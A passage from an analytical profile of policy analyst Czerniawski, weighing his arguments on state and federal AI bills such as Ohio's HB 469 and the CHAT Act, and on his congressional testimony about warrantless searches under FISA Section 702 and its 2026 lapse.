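In 2026 the legislature passed four AI bills. The broadest, SB 26-189, requires developers of automated decision-making technology to disclose its intended use. If a consumer alleges that AI played a part in a harmful decision, the lender, landlord or retailer that used it must explain the AI's role. The other three cover health insurers, psychotherapists and chatbots. In a hostile column for the Denver Gazette, *'Doing something' on AI will backfire*, Sengenberger argued that large technology companies had shaped the chatbot bill and would benefit from it at the expense of smaller rivals.

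That fits Czerniawski's belief that regulation favors large companies. But Sengenberger's witnesses were parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and they opposed the bill because it might shield companies from liability. They wanted a stronger law, so their complaint does not support Czerniawski's case for a lighter one.

Czerniawski also opposed Ohio House Bill 469, which would declare that AI systems are not sentient and deny them legal personhood, so they could not marry, own property or hold a decision-making role in a company. Representative Thaddeus Claggett wanted the bill to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine. He told Ohio Capital Journal that courts should hold that "it is the human who transgressed" (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*).

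In the Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea*, Czerniawski objected mainly to the definition of AI, which covered almost any software that follows rules to produce an output. He said this definition, combined with the ban on ownership, could void smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital assets automatically. He also feared that making users responsible for every AI output would discourage them from using AI to express themselves. Another concern was that developers would collect more data about users to prove they had "proper oversight and control".

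The objection to the definition is sound, and people who liked the bill shared it. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy center at Cleveland State University, called the proposal commendable but said it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the wording. The argument about smart contracts needs revision, because the bill would assign any assets associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing or operating it, which would not obviously void the contract. But it might give the developer a claim to money customers had deposited, which is also a serious problem.

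Czerniawski also said Ohio's laws on negligence, consumer protection and privacy already covered harm from software. Scott told the newspaper that product liability law generally does not cover such harm, because software is not tangible property. An injured person might still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer had been careless. Czerniawski recommended a "right to compute" bill and an AI sandbox instead. As of April 2026, Claggett's bill was still in committee in its original form, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

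### Age checks for chatbots

Czerniawski had a similar complaint about the definition in a federal bill, the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced it in September 2025 to protect minors from companion chatbots. The bill would have required companies to verify users' ages, link minors' accounts to their parents', block sexual content for minors and alert parents if a child expressed suicidal thoughts.

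On 17 September 2025 the Consumer Choice Center published his reply, *The CHAT Act*. He pointed out that the bill covered any software that simulates "interpersonal or emotional interaction". This would include ordinary chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, video game characters and conversation practice in the language app Duolingo.

He also objected to age checks, arguing that companies would hold very sensitive records even if they collected only what was "strictly necessary". He cited Tea, an app where women share information about men they might date, which had just suffered a leak of users' driver's licenses, selfies and private messages. He added that age checks make anonymous speech harder, and that many British users had avoided their country's checks by using virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location.

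The Tea leak is good evidence that storing identity documents is dangerous, but it is less relevant to methods that estimate a user's age without keeping a document. The British example supports his doubts that the checks work, though they will still stop some children even if others get around them. He preferred to let courts apply existing law first, with new legislation only if that failed, which leaves parents relying on lawsuits in the meantime.

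Husted and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a new version on 29 July 2026. It leaves out video game and customer service bots and sets different rules for educational, companion and health chatbots. Those changes answer part of Czerniawski's complaint about the definition, though nothing on record shows that he influenced them. Age checks remain, under the broader name "age assurance", along with privacy protections modeled on existing children's law. The new bill is also stricter in places. It would ban AI from giving minors crisis counseling and require companies to assess risks before releasing higher-risk systems, according to Husted's office in *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026).

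### Why he praises Utah

Czerniawski ended his article on the CHAT Act by recommending "the Utah way". Utah runs a sandbox and an AI Learning Lab, where officials study a technology before proposing rules for it. The lab's work on therapy chatbots led to a state law that he called light and reasonable.

He can support Utah's approach and still want federal law to override the states, because he objects mostly to what state rules demand of companies. Companies join a sandbox by choice, and a company elsewhere can ignore it, whereas California's rules bind any company that wants Californian customers. He also thinks legislators should identify a specific harm before they act, and Utah's lab gives them a way to look for one. On this view, Utah's chatbot law is acceptable because it was narrow and came after the study.

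He has called for both a preemptive federal standard and state sandboxes without explaining how they would work together. A state can waive only its own rules, so a federal law that replaced most of them would leave Utah's sandbox with fewer rules to waive. Depending on its wording, the federal law might also override the chatbot law he admires.

### Catastrophic risk

His article on Blackburn's outline leaves out the outline's two main sections on extreme dangers. One would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The other would create an Energy Department program to study dangers such as losing control of an AI system or an adversary using one as a weapon. Developers would have to comply with the program before deploying an advanced system. The omission is surprising because few parts of the outline come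 closer to the "bureaucratic approval" he opposes.

He has made no known statement on how likely such catastrophes are, or on the two main state laws about them. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own plans, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

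In March 2025, Czerniawski and Faith Burns criticized SB 1047, California's earlier bill on frontier models. That is the closest thing on record to a view from him on SB 53, which is a different law. His general preference for federal rules does not show what he thinks of SB 53's safety requirements.

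## Where does he testify, publish and appear?

Czerniawski has testified in person to the House Judiciary Committee twice, both times about government surveillance. He was a witness for the Republican majority each time, according to his later letter to the Senate, *CCC Encourages Congress to End Warrantless Surveillance Under FISA Section 702* (2026). He wants Congress to keep Section 702 but require agencies to get a warrant before using it to read Americans' messages.

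Intelligence agencies collect messages under Section 702 by sending orders to American communications companies. They had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI and other agencies can then search the resulting database for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Officials call this a query, but critics call it a backdoor search because the agencies would have needed a court order to collect the American's messages directly.

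### The April 2025 hearing

On 8 April 2025, while still at Americans for Prosperity, Czerniawski appeared before the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and federal government surveillance. According to the notice for the hearing, *A Continued Pattern of Government Surveillance of U.S. Citizens* (2025), the subcommittee was examining abuses of surveillance powers, the government's purchases of personal data, and new tools such as facial recognition.

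In written testimony with the same title, Czerniawski (2025) said the FBI had made 200,000 warrantless searches for Americans' communications in 2022. He listed improper searches for people at the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Black Lives Matter protesters, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and a US senator. He also accused the agencies of changing how they counted searches so that the reported number would fall. The FBI's published figure for 2022 is now 119,383, probably because of the new counting method. The list of improper searches is his better evidence, since it shows misuse regardless of how searches are counted.

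He asked for three reforms. The first was to require a warrant for searches aimed at Americans, with exceptions for emergencies, some cybersecurity work, and possible victims who consent to the search. Agencies could still search metadata, the record of who contacted whom, without a warrant. A House amendment to require such a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024.

The second would stop agencies from buying information that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, sell people's locations and internet records to the government. Czerniawski supported the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which had passed the House in the previous Congress. As an example, he cited 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers that had just filed for bankruptcy. He feared that its customers' DNA data might reach the government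 through a broker.

His third reform concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret and usually without an opposing side. He wanted its judges to appoint independent lawyers, known as amici, in sensitive cases unless they found it inappropriate. The amici would have access to the documents and could raise problems at any time. The Senate had backed a similar plan by 77 votes to 19.

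Unlike some reformers, he opposed letting Section 702 expire. He said that after Congress let Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act lapse in 2020, agencies carried on similar surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which has less transparency and less oversight from Congress. Brett Tolman, a former federal prosecutor who testified alongside him that December, said Congress could let Section 702 expire too, because the country had kept stopping threats after Section 215 lapsed. Both may be right about what followed the lapse, because agencies could have kept stopping threats under another legal authority.

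The testimony also contains his clearest argument for restricting AI, which concerns its use by government. He described how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and jailed him for 30 hours after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to security footage. He also described a Florida county's predictive policing program, which used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders and led to months of harassment. The county settled a lawsuit and admitted repeated constitutional violations. Czerniawski told the subcommittee that AI was neutral and that police should keep it, with rules to limit the harm from mistakes. He did not ask for a ban on either tool.

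He is stricter here than he is with companies because a company can't arrest anyone. But the facial recognition error in the Williams case came from software, and its maker could have reduced the risk by testing it better. His proposals covered only the police who used such tools.

He was less convincing on technical details. When Representative Brad Knott asked how agencies collect, store and access Section 702 data, he said only that they kept it on a secure server, then went back to arguing for a warrant. He was firmer when asked whether Congress could relax now that the FBI had new leaders, answering that administrations change, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. He also wanted the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board restored to full membership, after President Trump had fired its Democratic members.

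No intelligence official testified, so the program's defenders were subcommittee members. Daniel Goldman, a Democrat and former prosecutor, said warrants were not as simple as their supporters claimed, because Section 702 information often concerns emergencies. He added that the government had collected the information lawfully and that it covered a narrow set of Americans. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, called the program vital and wanted to improve it without dismantling it.

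The proposed emergency exception answers part of Goldman's objection. Gene Schaerr, a lawyer for a privacy group, also calculated from the FBI's numbers that the rule would require a warrant for at most three more searches a day. On the point about lawful collection, a federal court in New York had ruled in December 2024 that the FBI's warrantless searches in one case violated the Fourth Amendment, even though the government already held the data.

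### The December 2025 hearing

The full committee took up the law on 11 December 2025, four months before Section 702 was due to expire, and asked what Congress should change before renewing it. Czerniawski, by then at the Consumer Choice Center, repeated his three reforms and added a fourth, which was to narrow the definition of an "electronic communication service provider", a business that the government can order to help with surveillance.

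Congress had widened that definition in 2024. Czerniawski explained in the Consumer Choice Center's *What I Told Congress About Section 702 and FISA* that the surveillance court had ruled that the old definition didn't cover one business. The details are classified, but press reports suggested it was a data center. Congress could have just added data centers to the law, but it chose much broader language. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, told the committee that the new wording covered almost any service business with access to communications equipment, including office landlords. Hotels, restaurants and libraries are exempt, so Czerniawski exaggerated a little in April when he said it covered virtually everybody.

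Much of his opening statement was about public trust. He cited a Gallup poll in which 41 percent of Americans rated the FBI's work highly, well below ten years earlier. He argued that people are less likely to cooperate with an agency they fear. The poll is weak evidence about Section 702, because Americans had many other reasons to think less of the FBI in those years.

Lee gave the best defense of the existing law, which she had sponsored in 2024. The law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit every one. The department's inspector general had found that improper searches no longer appeared to be widespread, and that most remaining errors were clerical. Lee acknowledged that the review covered only one year, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence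 Surveillance Act* (2026).

The FBI's reported searches had fallen to 5,518 in 2024, but Czerniawski's account of the hearing still used the 2022 figure of 200,000 and didn't mention the decline. Goitein addressed the decline, saying the FBI had been using a tool that searched for particular people's messages without counting the searches or getting the required approvals, so nobody knew the true total. Schaerr added that if the number was small, getting warrants would be easy.

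Czerniawski told the committee that a manager's approval does not protect people as a judge's does, and he called the warrant a "must have" for renewal. That argument applies regardless of the number of searches. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, raised the harder question of what should happen when an agent reasonably suspects an American of plotting mass murder with foreigners but can't yet show the probable cause that a warrant requires. Goitein replied that the agent could use the emergency exception if the threat was immediate, and other investigative methods if it wasn't. Czerniawski's exemption for metadata would also help, since the agent could check whether the suspect was in touch with a foreign target. Even so, some useful searches would come later or not at all, a real drawback of the reform that Czerniawski has said little about.

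Johnson also complained that the committee had again invited nobody from the intelligence agencies. Klein (2026) gave a fuller defense of Section 702 in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2026, calling it probably the government's most valuable source of intelligence. Klein said it had contributed to 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily briefing in 2023 and had helped to find leaders of al Qaeda and ISIS. These are strong reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, which Czerniawski also wants, but they don't show how much of the value comes from warrantless searches of those messages for information about Americans. Representative Thomas Massie told the December hearing that he had asked intelligence chiefs in a classified meeting for one case that a warrant rule would have ruined, and that they had none.

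### What Congress has done since

Congress has not adopted the warrant requirement, and it has let Section 702 lapse. In April 2026, Republican defectors defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress then postponed the deadline twice, first by ten days and then to 12 June. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026).

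On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218, and the law expired the next day. Most Democrats voted no because Trump had installed Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and some conservatives did so because the bill lacked reforms, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026).

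Surveillance under the lapsed authority continues because the surveillance court approves the program a year at a time, and its latest approval, from March 2026, is still valid. The Brennan Center calculates that companies must keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027. Czerniawski's warning that agencies would turn to a less accountable authority has therefore not yet been tested.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Some members wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Congress had done with a short extension in 2023. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees favored renewal before the new Congress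 arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, held out for major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, more than the year before but far below the 2022 total.

### Articles and the outlets in his biography

Czerniawski made the same argument in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. In *Protecting America Without The Surveillance State Starts With Fixing FISA*, he said that Congress, the administration and the intelligence agencies had a "second chance" to reform Section 702 and should stop putting it off. He wanted a renewal that respected the law as much as it protected the country. He wrote the piece after joining the Consumer Choice Center, and the reference to a second chance suggests that it followed one of the 2026 extensions.

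His other known opinion pieces are mostly about markets and speech. The Foundation for Economic Education published his defense of Section 230 in 2020. He has also written about Google's dominance for Reason, a libertarian magazine, and about pessimism for The Daily Signal, a conservative site.

The list of outlets in his biographical notes is much longer. According to the note under the Daily Wire article, the New York Post, Newsmax and Newsweek have featured his work. Other notes add The Hill, Morning Consult and U.S. News and World Report, and his 2020 note included The National Interest, The Salt Lake Tribune and The Washington Examiner. No dated article by him in any of these nine outlets is on record. The notes may still be accurate, since "featured" could mean an opinion piece, a quotation or, for Newsmax, a television interview. He also mentions "my analysis for WIRED" in his post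 about the December hearing, but nothing else on record confirms it.

### Podcasts, conferences and press coverage

Most of his documented interviews were with friendly hosts. He appeared on the CyberBites Podcast during his Libertas years and discussed surveillance on the *American Potential* podcast in July 2024, before the two episodes on AI. FreedomFest listed him in 2024, but the subject of his talk is not on record.

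Reporters have cited him less often. Government Technology quoted him at length on Utah's privacy plan in 2020, and Military.com's *Americans' Privacy and Data* (2025) named him among the December witnesses. His employers have given his testimony more attention than the press has. For example, a month after the April hearing, Americans for Prosperity, where he then worked, summarized his testimony in *Taking back control of our privacy* (2025). At the December hearing, Representative Andy Biggs entered another of the group's articles on surveillance into the official record.

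Czerniawski therefore speaks mainly to legislators and to readers who already distrust government, so he seldom has to persuade people who want more regulation of AI. This audience is more useful to him on surveillance, because the warrant amendment failed on a tied vote in 2024 and, by Massie's account, the Republican Speaker cast the deciding vote against it.
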